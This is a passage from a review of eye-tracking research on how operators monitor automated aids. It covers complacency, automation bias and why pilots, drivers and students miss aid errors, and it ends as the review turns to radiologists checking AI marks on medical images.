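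The researchers randomly assigned 62 students to three groups. One had no aid, one had a timeline that showed when each aircraft would reach the ship, and one had a change log, a table that automatically recorded every change in the aircraft around the ship. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the display disappeared for 24 seconds while the students answered three questions about the mission. The interruption resembled a SAGAT freeze, except that the aircraft kept moving.

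| After the interruption | No aid | Timeline | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 2.6 s |
| Moves between screen areas in the first 3 s | 2.67 | 2.01 | 1.85 |
| First look in the same area as the last look before | 49% | 79% | 64% |

Students with either aid took longer to resume the task after an interruption than students with no aid. Their decisions also seemed to stay slower than usual for longer, though that result narrowly missed significance. Students with no aid destroyed hostile aircraft farther from the ship than those with the timeline did. The difference between no aid and the change log was in the same direction but was not significant. The aids' effect on defence did not depend on whether there had been an interruption, so it was not limited to recovery from interruptions. Students with the change log also reported a higher mental load than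 those with no aid.

Both aids had improved situation awareness in an earlier study with this simulation, but they then weakened the defence of the ship. This is an example of how awareness and performance can be only loosely connected.

Hodgetts and colleagues used gaze to investigate why students without an aid recovered faster after an interruption. Students with an aid spent only about 4% to 7% of their looking time on it after an interruption, so they were not absorbed in reading it. But they moved their gaze between areas of the screen less often and concentrated on the centre of the radar. The researchers suggest that deciding whether to consult the aid took up attention, so these students took in less of the rest of the display. Students without an aid may have recovered faster because they took in more of it.

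This is plausible, but the researchers compared only group averages. To test whether gaze predicts recovery, they would also have to report whether students who scanned more widely recovered faster within each group. One difference between the groups is also suspiciously large. After an interruption, the first recorded look went to the outer part of the radar in 117 of 165 cases without an aid, but in only 3 of 165 with the timeline. Adding a panel changed the screen layout, so some of the difference may reflect how the areas of interest lined up with what the students were looking at.

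The study does show that dwell time on an aid is a poor guide to the aid's influence. Adding a panel that people rarely looked at slowed them down. A designer who knew only that operators spent 5% of their time looking at such a panel might mistakenly think it harmless, if not very useful.

### Detection, speed and correctness

The dial and radar studies allow a rough comparison between outcomes. The table shows squared correlations for the dial task so that both studies are on the same scale.

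| Outcome | Variation explained across events | Variation explained across people |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a crossing (de Winter and colleagues) | 10% | 61% |
| Time taken to classify an aircraft (Vachon and Tremblay) | 78% | 69% |
| Classifying it correctly (Vachon and Tremblay) | Less than 1% | 46%, almost all from pupil size |

Gaze better predicts outcomes that depend more directly on looking. It is closely linked to decision time because people spend most of that time looking. A person usually has to look at the dial to detect a crossing, but can look and still miss the crossing. To classify an aircraft correctly, a person has to read the cues, remember them, count them and apply the rule, and a counting mistake may not affect where they look.

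We should not expect these percentages to hold in a cockpit or control room. *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems* (Johnson and Buczkowski, 2026) pooled 26 eye-tracking studies of simulation-based training and found that the link between gaze and performance depended strongly on how well the simulation preserved the way people process information in the real task. Watching random pointers preserves the scanning in a pilot's job but leaves out most of the reasoning.

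For operators with a decision aid, the strong link between gaze and decision speed could even be misleading. An operator who accepts a recommendation without checking it will look at very little and decide quickly, so gaze would correctly predict a fast decision whether the aid was right or wrong. To predict whether the operator will catch a mistake by the aid, researchers need to know whether the operator looked at the readings that contradict it.

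## Does relying on the aid draw the eyes away from the evidence?

Operators with several tasks tend to look less at the raw data when they have a reliable aid. This can free time for other work, but it can also leave them unable to catch the aid's mistakes. Researchers disagree about when checking less amounts to complacency.

### The attention account

The leading explanation of complacency is that operators have limited attention and direct it where they expect it to do the most good. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for the operator's attention. A pilot who stops steering soon sees the aircraft drift but usually sees no ill effect from not checking an automated gauge, so attention moves to the manual work. In the SEEV model's terms, the raw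 data have low expectancy.

The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. It also described attention as central to automation bias, which leads to both commission errors and omission errors (failing to act because the aid gave no warning).

The founding result comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine dealt with malfunctions on the engine gauges. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

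Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the gauges were not too hard to read.

However, the experiment did not record gaze. The researchers watched the participants' eyes informally on video and saw no systematic difference between the groups. The experiment therefore showed that participants missed failures when they were busy, but not that they had stopped looking.

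### What eye trackers added

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and 24 participants, six in each of four groups. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, and left the rest to the participant. Reliability stayed high for one group, stayed low for another, and alternated between high and low for the remaining two.

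The group whose aid had constant high reliability detected the fewest failures and went longest between looks at the gauges. Across all participants, longer gaps were associated with fewer detections (correlation of −0.57). That supports the attention account, but the 189 observations come from at most 24 people. The correlation also pools the groups, so a single group that looked less and detected less could account for much of it.

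Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless doubted that these participants were complacent, because the group's gaps between looks lengthened over the first three blocks but then shrank towards those of the other groups. Complacency, they reasoned, should have grown with experience of reliable automation. This argument is weak because the groups' changes over time did not differ significantly, so the pattern could be noise among six people. The fourth block also opened the second session, just after participants had first rated their trust in the automation, and being asked about trust may have prompted them to check more.

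In the replication, participants with constant low reliability detected failures about as well as those with varying reliability, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues had found poor detection at both constant levels. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that a difference in procedure explained this, since they could not obtain every detail of the original. Constant reliability may therefore matter less than the figures of 33% and 82% suggest.

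Professionals show a similar pattern. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload, but with an inaccurate aid they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than with no aid. Controllers who missed the conflict had fixated on the radar less with the aid than without it.

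This result supports the attention account more directly, because it links less looking at the raw data to missing a specific event. But as with Moore's student drivers, noticing may have led to looking rather than the reverse.

An aid can also draw the eyes toward the evidence. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined a simulated task in which people had both a more advanced aid and highlighting that drew their attention to aircraft that might conflict. People were worse at catching the advanced aid's failures when the highlighting failed as well. The researchers inferred that people had relied too much on the highlighting to guide where they looked. Highlighting the raw data therefore helps people check an aid only if the highlighting doesn't fail when the aid does.

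### Where the attention goes

If attention moves from automated to manual work, people should look more at the manual tasks and less at the automated one. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack (2025) tested 48 people on a newer version of the same kind of flight simulation. This time the steering could be automated, while participants always monitored gauges, answered radio calls and managed fuel themselves.

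| Steering | Fixations on steering | Fixations on the other three tasks | Steering's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 476 | 733 | 39% |
| Automatic, failing half the time | 465 | 785 | 37% |
| Automatic, reliable | 234 | 1,010 | 19% |

With reliable automation, fixations on the steering fell by half. Nearly all of the lost fixations moved to the other tasks, and people did better at those tasks. A designer would want this shift, since the automation in that condition never failed.

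With unreliable automation (the middle row), people made 465 fixations on the steering, almost as many as the 476 they made in the manual condition. If they had looked at the steering as they did in the manual condition whenever they had to steer, and as they did in the reliable condition whenever they did not, they would have made about 355 fixations, halfway between 234 and 476. They therefore probably kept watching the steering even while the automation was working.

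The instructions also affected gaze. Stasch and Mack sometimes told participants to put steering first and scored them partly on how seldom their eyes moved between tasks. Under those instructions, people fixated the reliably automated steering 281 times, compared with 188 when all tasks had equal priority. Operators' priorities can therefore partly offset the tendency to look less at an automated task.

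### Missed faults and false alarms

An aid that raises alerts can miss a problem or give a false alarm, and these two failures affect gaze differently. Joachim Meyer distinguished reliance, which is trusting the aid's silence enough not to check the raw data, from compliance, which is responding promptly to an alert.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested the distinction with 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone, searched a camera view for camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no aid, and the others had an auditory alert for gauge failures. The alert was always right for one group. For the other two it was right 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms in one group and mostly missed failures in the other. The researchers told the pilots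 which kind of error to expect.

| Alert | Time on gauges, quiet periods | Time on camera view, quiet periods | Time until first look at gauges, busy periods | Failures detected, busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 50.0% | 19 s | 92% |
| Always right | 5.7% | 58.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 56.4% | 16 s | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 45.5% | 4.0 s | 58% |

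Pilots with the perfect alert spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as unaided pilots did, and more time looking at the camera view. Pilots whose alert often missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alert. They could not assume that all was well when the alert was silent, but when it sounded, they looked at the gauges within four seconds.

Pilots who had many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, 11.5 seconds longer than pilots with the perfect alert. Their responses came about 19 seconds later than those of the perfect-alert group. Wickens and colleagues suggest that they spent the other seven seconds or so of this delay checking the gauges to see whether the alarm was genuine.

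In busy periods, pilots with either faulty alert were worse at detecting failures than pilots with no alert. The dwell times come only from quiet periods, when every group detected every failure, so they don't show whether pilots with the miss-prone alert were watching the gauges closely when they overlooked failures in busy periods.

The dwell times for all the areas of the display add up to between 104% and 111%, so they are more useful for comparing groups than as exact shares. The 19 seconds for unaided pilots is hard to reconcile with their average response time of 11.5 seconds, since they had to look before they could respond. Judging by the published statistics, only 30 pilots entered the analysis, seven or eight per group. Pilots clearly looked less with the perfect alert, but some of the other differences would not have passed a conventional two-sided test.

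In a larger experiment, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*) had 96 people monitor displays whose automation was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they overlooked more failures overall when workload was high. The gap between misses and false alarms fits the idea that people relied on the automation, because a false alarm gives them a reason to look at the raw data and a miss does not.

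### How often should an operator check?

Pilots with the perfect alert still spent 5.7% of their time on the gauges, although the researchers had told them it was reliable every time. They looked less than everyone else, but it would be unreasonable to call them complacent, because low dwell time shows a failure of monitoring only if the operator should have looked more.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the optimal rate will miss some failures. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, for example, each failure disappeared after 10 seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught only about half, even if that rate was sensible given the other tasks. On this view, operators are complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate.

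That rate depends on how likely a failure is, how much it costs and what the operator gives up by looking. In the simplest case, where one check is certain to catch any failure in that minute and prevent its cost, a check is worth making if

chance of failure × cost of failure > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes time from other tasks, a loss of 2 units, and an uncaught failure causes a loss of 500 units. If a failure has a 1% chance of occurring each minute, a check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5 units, so it is worth making. At 0.2%, it prevents an average loss of only 1 unit, less than the 2 units lost by checking. A check is worth making only if the chance of failure is above 0.4%.

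At 0.2%, checking every minute for an hour would cost 120 units to prevent an average loss of 60. An operator who never looked at the raw data would make the better choice but would miss every failure. An investigator who examined the gaze recording after a failure could easily call the operator complacent.

The answer changes if a failure does damage until somebody notices it. Suppose that it costs 500 units for every minute it continues. An operator who checks every T minutes will notice a failure after T ÷ 2 minutes on average, so with a chance p of failure per minute the average cost per minute is

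2 ÷ T + p × 500 × T ÷ 2

This is lowest when T = √(4 ÷ 500p), which gives a check about every 54 seconds when p is 1% and every two minutes when p is 0.2%. When failures become five times rarer, the operator should keep checking but wait a little over twice as long between checks.

Operators also have to estimate the failure rate from experience, which is hard when failures are rare. If the true rate were 0.5% a minute, high enough to justify checking every minute in the simple case, more than a fifth of operators would still work for five hours without a failure. Those who rarely check may not find out about the failures that do occur. Bagheri and Jamieson did not tell participants about failures they had missed, so a participant who seldom looked could easily have overestimated the automation's reliability.

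The optimal-rate argument makes their results look less damning. Participants with constant high reliability had two failures to find in ten minutes, compared with seven at low reliability, so each look was less likely to reveal one. Participants whose automation alternated between the levels detected more failures even in blocks with only two, but they had seen blocks with seven, so they had good reason to keep checking in case the automation got worse again.

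We cannot tell whether the first group checked too little. The experiment treated the three tasks as equally important but did not specify how serious it was to miss a gauge failure or let the aircraft drift, so there is no optimal checking rate to compare with. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that more general conclusions would require such a comparison. In air traffic control, a missed conflict could be so serious that even a tiny failure rate would justify frequent looks at the radar. The controllers' reduced looking is therefore more worrying than the students', even without an exact optimal rate.

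Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their argument that the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals. If training or experience has given operators the wrong idea of the failure rate, they may be checking sensibly given what they believe. Dekker and Hollnagel complained that no observation could refute a claim of complacency. Comparing gaze with a checking rate set in advance would also answer that complaint, because an operator who checked at least that often would refute the claim.

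### Does gaze measure trust?

Looking away from the raw data may be a sign of trust in the aid. *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues, tested this with 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they worked on a visually demanding task. People who reported more trust in the automation tended to monitor it less often, and those whose trust grew during the session tended to monitor it less as time went on. Hergeth and colleagues suggested that, with further refinement, gaze might be used to infer drivers' trust.

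Other results are less consistent. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people who trusted the aid more tended to go longer between looks at the gauges, but the correlation of 0.34 accounts for only 12% of the variation. Their four groups differed clearly in gaze but not significantly in trust. With six people per group, the trust comparison had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference, so trust may still have differed. In another driving simulator, where people were passengers, changing the car's driving style affected their trust ratings but not their gaze.

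Stasch and Mack's participants trusted the reliable steering more than the unreliable steering, with average ratings of 5.35 and 3.28, and looked at it half as often. This is weaker support for gaze as a measure of trust than it appears, because participants had to steer for themselves whenever the automation failed. They would have looked at the steering more in the unreliable condition even if their trust had not changed.

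*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to make sense of the mixed results. It treats trust as an attitude that researchers cannot observe directly, and separates it from trusting behaviour, in which a person takes a risk by depending on the automation. Perceived risk influences whether the attitude leads to the behaviour. In these terms, leaving the raw data unchecked is a behaviour, and trust is only one possible reason for it. A controller may trust an aid but still check it because a collision would be catastrophic.

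People can also confuse complacency with trust. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring. They developed a questionnaire to measure a person's general tendency towards it, and they consider this tendency similar to but distinct from trust. A person who trusts a highly reliable aid and checks it at the optimal rate is not complacent, and a person may check a poor aid too little even though they distrust it.

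Researchers who want to use gaze to measure trust therefore need to hold workload and risk constant, or at least measure them, and ask operators about their trust. Otherwise they may mistake an operator who has no time to check the aid for one who sees no need to.

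## Why do operators look at the right information and still make the wrong decision?

Some operators miss an aid's mistakes because they never look at the raw data. Others look at the readings that contradict the aid and follow it anyway. Their eye recordings can look much like those of operators who catch the mistake, so researchers need other evidence to find out what went wrong.

Suppose that the pilot in the engine example looks at the normal oil pressure and still shuts the engine down. There are four possible causes:

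- The pilot's attention was elsewhere, for instance on a radio call.
- The pilot was attending to the panel but did not register the value, perhaps because the fire message had led them to expect a different one.
- The pilot registered that the pressure was normal but did not understand that a burning engine would be unlikely to produce that reading.
- The pilot understood the contradiction but overruled the reading, on the grounds that the warning system was more likely to be right.

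Each cause has its own remedy. Teaching more about engines would help a pilot who didn't understand the reading, but not one whose mind was wandering.

### Attention is elsewhere

People can keep their eyes on an instrument while thinking about something else. *Vigilance Impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) examines why pilots miss things they are supposed to monitor. Airlines had already told monitoring pilots to call out when the aircraft approached or left an assigned altitude, but accidents involving lapses in monitoring continued. According to Mumaw and Billman's summary of the study, pilots sometimes thought about something other than what they were looking at, such as an upcoming holiday or a family matter.

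The pilots seemed to have some control over mind-wandering, and may have suppressed it when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. That would not help much when a reliable aid fails without warning, because the pilot has no reason to pay closer attention at that moment.

Listening can also take attention away from what a person is looking at. A pilot working out a complicated clearance change over the radio may look at a display the whole time and take in little of it. Moore's student drivers may have had the same problem when they had to repeat phrases from a language lesson.

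In 1997, Duley and colleagues tested whether complacency is only a matter of where people look. They superimposed the display for an automated task on the display for a manual one, so that operators had both in front of them, but complacency persisted. Manzey and colleagues cite the experiment as an earlier sign that people can stop attending to information they are looking at.

The experiment is limited evidence that people fixate an automated task and still miss its failures, because it does not show how often they did so. Superimposing the two displays puts the automated task near the point of gaze, but a person busy with the manual task may still fixate only the parts that belong to it. The result does show that putting the automated task in a convenient position is not enough to make people monitor it.

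### The value is seen but not registered

People can also concentrate on a scene and miss something in plain view because they are attending to another part of it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris (1999), viewers had to follow one element of the action in a video. Almost half failed to notice unexpected events in the same place, such as a "gorilla" walking through. Mumaw and Billman give an aviation example, the crash of Spanair flight 5022, in which a visual check before take-off did not reveal that the flaps were set wrongly.

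Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, looked for inattentional blindness in ten airline crews who flew simulated approaches to Memphis. In 28 flights (27 according to another passage), a second aircraft converged on the crew's path and was visible on the navigation display. They classified 13 of these flights as apparent inattentional blindness because neither pilot commented on the other aircraft while it was converging. In seven of the 13, the crew dealt with the problem only at low altitude, after the other aircraft had landed. In the other six, nobody mentioned it.

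At least one of the pilots was looking at the display about 27% of the time during the conflicts, and an average look lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds. Dill and Young considered that long enough to detect the other aircraft.

However, the area of interest was the whole navigation display, so the pilots may have been looking at another part of it. Pilots who said nothing may also have noticed the other aircraft. In one flight without any comment, the pilots had decided it was safe to land, which suggests they had seen it. The results depended heavily on the scenario. Nobody commented in six of the seven flights in which an aircraft turned directly across the crew's path, compared with one of the ten in which an aircraft converged early. Dill and Young suggest that pilots may have thought some of the conflicts were a normal part of the simulation.

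### Checking everything and still following wrong advice

Manzey and colleagues had better evidence about what people had checked, although they did not track anyone's eyes. In their life-support simulation, readings such as tank levels and valve flows stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers logged these clicks. Each fault had known symptoms, so they could list exactly which values a student had to see to check a diagnosis. The simplest faults required two values, and the hardest required two values plus two test actions.

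In the first experiment, 42 of the 56 students worked with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. While the aid was right, these students completed 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, so they looked careful in the log. Yet 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

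The second experiment used only the most automated aid. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all 88 one at the end. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, two followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
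| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, had skipped a necessary check | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, had checked everything necessary | 11 | 5 |

The attention account of complacency fits the students who skipped a check. But across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had uncovered all the information they needed to reject it. Software that warned students only about skipped checks would have missed more than half of these errors.

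#### How long they spent on each value

In the first experiment, the students who caught the error checked about as many values as those who missed it. The two groups also spent about the same time on each value while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error spent much longer on each value, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis worked at their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that the second group had kept checking the values but no longer paid attention to them. They called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They thought it unlikely that these students had misunderstood or discounted the values, because the students were well trained and the values clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

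An eye tracker would have strengthened this conclusion, because a click uncovers a value but doesn't show that the student looked at it. Some of these students may have clicked without looking, which is a different failure from looking without seeing. But a click is deliberate, so it is better evidence than a fixation that the student meant to check the value.

Operators probably looked longer because they had noticed the contradiction. Duration is still a useful indicator. If people linger when they notice a contradiction, a look of ordinary length at a contradictory value is a sign that the operator may have missed it, which a count of looks would not reveal. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2008 study of pilots by Schriver and colleagues, in which more attention to the cues relevant to a failure was associated with more accurate decisions.

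A long look can also mean slow reading, so researchers have to compare its duration with what is normal for the same person and task. The students who caught the error stood out because they took longer than in their own earlier checks. Manzey and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the second experiment, so the evidence is still limited to one wrong diagnosis in one group of students.

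#### What they could recall

The second experiment tested directly what the students had taken in. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The researchers then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which values the student had checked and how the critical values related to each other.

*Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of this experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, explains how they used the students' answers to classify errors. If a student had skipped necessary values, they classed the error as incomplete checking. If the student had uncovered all the necessary values but could not report what they showed, they classed it as checking without awareness. If the student could report that the values contradicted the aid but had still followed it, they classed the error as discounting the contradiction.

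Of the five students who followed the wrong diagnosis after a complete check, four could not correctly recall what they had uncovered. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two values, although the log showed that he had uncovered both. The fifth knew about all the contradictory information but could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

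The difference between four in five and four in 77 is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few errors. The reason for the poor recall is less certain. The students would have seen a normal nitrogen flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may never have registered the real value, or they may have registered it but later remembered a value that fitted the diagnosis they had accepted. Asking immediately makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out, and critics of SAGAT raise a similar objection to any test that depends on memory.

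The student who could not recall the relation between two values may also belong in a different category. He may have read both values correctly but not worked out what they meant together. The classification has no category for this failure to understand, perhaps because the researchers had tried to prevent it by admitting only students who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand. Working operators often understand their systems less completely than these students understood theirs.

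### The value is registered but not understood

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied experienced professionals using a more complicated system. Twenty airline pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers recorded their actions and gaze. The researchers introduced problems during the flight, such as false mode labels and unsuitable settings, and also tested how well the pilots understood the automation.

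In one of these problems, the researchers put the autopilot into a mode called VNAV ALT while the aircraft was cruising. In this mode, the autopilot would not begin the descent at the planned point. To descend on schedule, the pilots had to notice this and change the mode to VNAV PTH. A display in front of them showed the current mode throughout.

Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had fixated the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it, and seven apparently did not look at it. If the four successful pilots all looked at the label, then nine of the 13 who looked (69%) failed to act. Results were similar for the other problems, where very few of the pilots who fixated the relevant information corrected the fault.

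Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, so they probably had not overruled the label. A pilot who had knowingly stayed in VNAV ALT would have expected the aircraft to stay level. Their surprise does not show whether they failed to register the mode or failed to understand it, and Mumaw and Billman accept that it could have been either. The names of the two modes differ only in their last three letters, so a pilot who expected VNAV PTH could easily have read only "VNAV".

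But the pilots who were surprised also did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level, which suggests a gap in their knowledge. Sarter and colleagues likewise concluded that pilots sometimes did not process the mode labels deeply enough to see what they implied. They blamed this partly on pilots' incomplete understanding of complex modes and partly on displays that made it hard to see what the automation was doing.

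These pilots were far more experienced than Manzey's students, but the students had learned a small system with nine possible faults and had passed a test on it. The two groups may therefore have had different reasons for deciding wrongly after a complete check. The students most likely did not register the values, while the pilots are at least as likely to have not understood them.

### The value is understood but overruled

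Overruling the evidence is the cause closest to the everyday meaning of "bias", but only one of the 88 students in Manzey's second experiment clearly did it. It may be more common when the automation has mostly worked well for some time and people expect it to handle the next problem too.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Driving automation acts by itself, unlike a decision aid, but a driver who supervises it also has to notice when it is wrong. The car steered itself behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, which became visible about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

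In two of the three experiments, with 76 drivers in total, the car did nothing to avoid the obstacle. The drivers had read or heard beforehand that the car had limitations and that they might have to intervene. If they looked away too much, the car also reminded them to watch the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

More detailed instructions made little difference. Five of the 16 drivers who had read a two-page manual crashed (31%), as did 16 of the 60 who had been told explicitly in classroom training that the car would not brake for certain obstacles (27%). Having to hold the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 trained drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not.

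The phrase "eyes on the obstacle" is more precise than the measurement. The researchers judged from video whether a driver was looking ahead through the windscreen or elsewhere. They did not record whether the driver fixated the obstacle. In the last few seconds the obstacle was directly ahead, so drivers who were looking at the road probably saw it. It is less clear that they saw it earlier. The garbage bag first came into view briefly, about 14 seconds before the car reached it. All five drivers who crashed in the manual-only experiment were looking toward it then, but four of them said they had not noticed it at that point.

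In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed recordings of the same 76 drivers to find when each one first looked surprised, took hold of the wheel and steered. They also compared drivers by how much they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
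| First sign of surprise (median) | 7.6 s before the obstacle | 7.3 s before |
| Began to steer (median) | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

The remaining four drivers gave a middling rating and did not crash. Trust was related to how long drivers waited before acting, but apparently not to how soon they noticed that something was wrong, since high-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, and about half never tried to steer.

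However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had just crashed may have reported high trust partly to explain why they did nothing. Failure to register the obstacle may also have contributed to some crashes. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who avoided the obstacle, though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

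Several drivers' comments afterwards suggest that they had understood the danger. One had been about to steer around the bag but held back, believing the car would do it. Others pointed out that this was a controlled test and that a collision would probably have been harmless, which would not be true on a public road. The drivers who waited for the car had judged the obstacle correctly but were wrong about what the automation would do. It is unclear whether they had misunderstood the instructions about its limitations or had come to discount them during the drive. The drivers in the manual-only experiment had even seen the car drift into the next lane by mistake after about 15 minutes, and six of the 16 had not intervened.

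*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, provides similar evidence. Drivers began to respond to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when the car controlled its own steering and speed than when they drove by hand. The study found only one significant difference between the two conditions in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and the researchers suspected it was a false positive. Gaze alone would have given little sign that the drivers were less ready to act.

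### Finding out which cause applies

Mumaw and Billman argue that researchers and airline trainers should not use eye tracking as their only measure of awareness. They describe a sequence that runs from looking at information to becoming aware of it, understanding it, projecting what will happen and acting. Gaze covers only the beginning of this sequence, so to find out which step failed, researchers need to combine it with what operators do, say and know.

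For example, suppose that a pilot has looked at the VNAV ALT label and taken no action. The researcher could hide the display and ask for the current mode, test whether the pilot knows what that mode does, and ask why the pilot left it unchanged. If only one cause is at work, the answers should differ as follows:

| Cause | Can name the mode? | Knows what it does? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
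| Attention elsewhere | No | Yes | Was thinking about something else |
| Not registered | No | Yes | Believed that the mode was VNAV PTH |
| Not understood | Yes | No | Expected VNAV ALT to start the descent |
| Overruled | Yes | Yes | Had a reason to leave the mode unchanged |

We can't tell whether a pilot's mind wandered or the pilot failed to register the label by asking what the mode was, because the pilot would be unable to name it in either case. The pilot's own explanation is the only evidence in the table that separates the two, and people may not know or admit that they were daydreaming. Recording what pilots say during the flight can help, because a pilot who has just called out the speed and altitude was probably thinking about the instruments.

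Asking operators to speak or answer questions can also change what they do. Pilots who know they will have to name the current mode may check it more often than usual. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend making these tests part of the pilots' normal duties as far as possible, for example by asking them to tell each other what they notice and why they are acting.

Mumaw and Billman propose appropriate control actions as the gold standard for measuring situation awareness, but actions show awareness only if the operator could not have acted correctly without it. An operator who accepts every recommendation will act correctly whenever the aid is right, even without looking at the raw data. To infer awareness from actions, researchers therefore have to include cases in which the aid is wrong or silent, as Manzey and Sarter did. When several actions would be appropriate, Mumaw and Billman suggest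 judging the outcome, such as whether the aircraft met its altitude and speed limits.

Operators can also be aware of something they never fixated, so gaze can understate their awareness. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots can notice movement in their peripheral vision, such as a rapidly changing airspeed scale or a large movement by the other pilot. They often then look directly at whatever moved, but the eye tracker records that look and not what prompted it. Fox's instructors flew worse when they could see only the instrument they were fixating, so they must have been using peripheral vision in this way.

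A missing fixation is therefore stronger evidence of unawareness for some kinds of information than for others. A pilot can notice from the corner of the eye that the airspeed is changing quickly, but must look directly at the label to tell VNAV ALT from VNAV PTH. If a pilot calls out a falling airspeed without having looked at it, the voice recording contains evidence of awareness that the eye recording lacks.

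## What does gaze show when people check the output of current AI systems?

Much of the recent eye-tracking research on AI advice comes from radiology. An AI system marks the part of a medical image where it detects signs of disease, and a radiologist decides whether the disease is there. One recording captures the radiologist's attention to both the raw data (the image) and the advice (the mark). Biopsies and later scans often show whether the patient had the disease, so researchers can tell which marks were correct.

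### How a mark can help or harm

A mark can draw the radiologist's gaze to a lesion, an abnormal area such as a tumour. How much this helps depends on why radiologists miss lesions without it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early study by Kundel and Nodine, who sorted missed nodules on chest X-rays by where and how long the radiologist had looked. They called a miss a search error if the radiologist never fixated the nodule, a recognition error if the gaze was within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if the gaze was there longer. They reasoned that a longer look meant the radiologist had picked out the nodule but misjudged it.

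About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so getting radiologists to look in the right place would address less than a third of them. A mark may help with the others by giving radiologists a reason to look again.

Marks can also do harm. A radiologist who has checked every mark may search the rest of the image less, and a false mark takes time to dismiss. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe studied the effect on search with 47 untrained people who looked for targets hidden in visual noise. The aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In one of their two experiments, people with the aid examined less of the search area and missed unmarked targets more often than people without it.

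Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's AI marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports an eye-tracking study in which such software drew radiologists' attention to polyps in bowel scans sooner, but they took longer to read the scans.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

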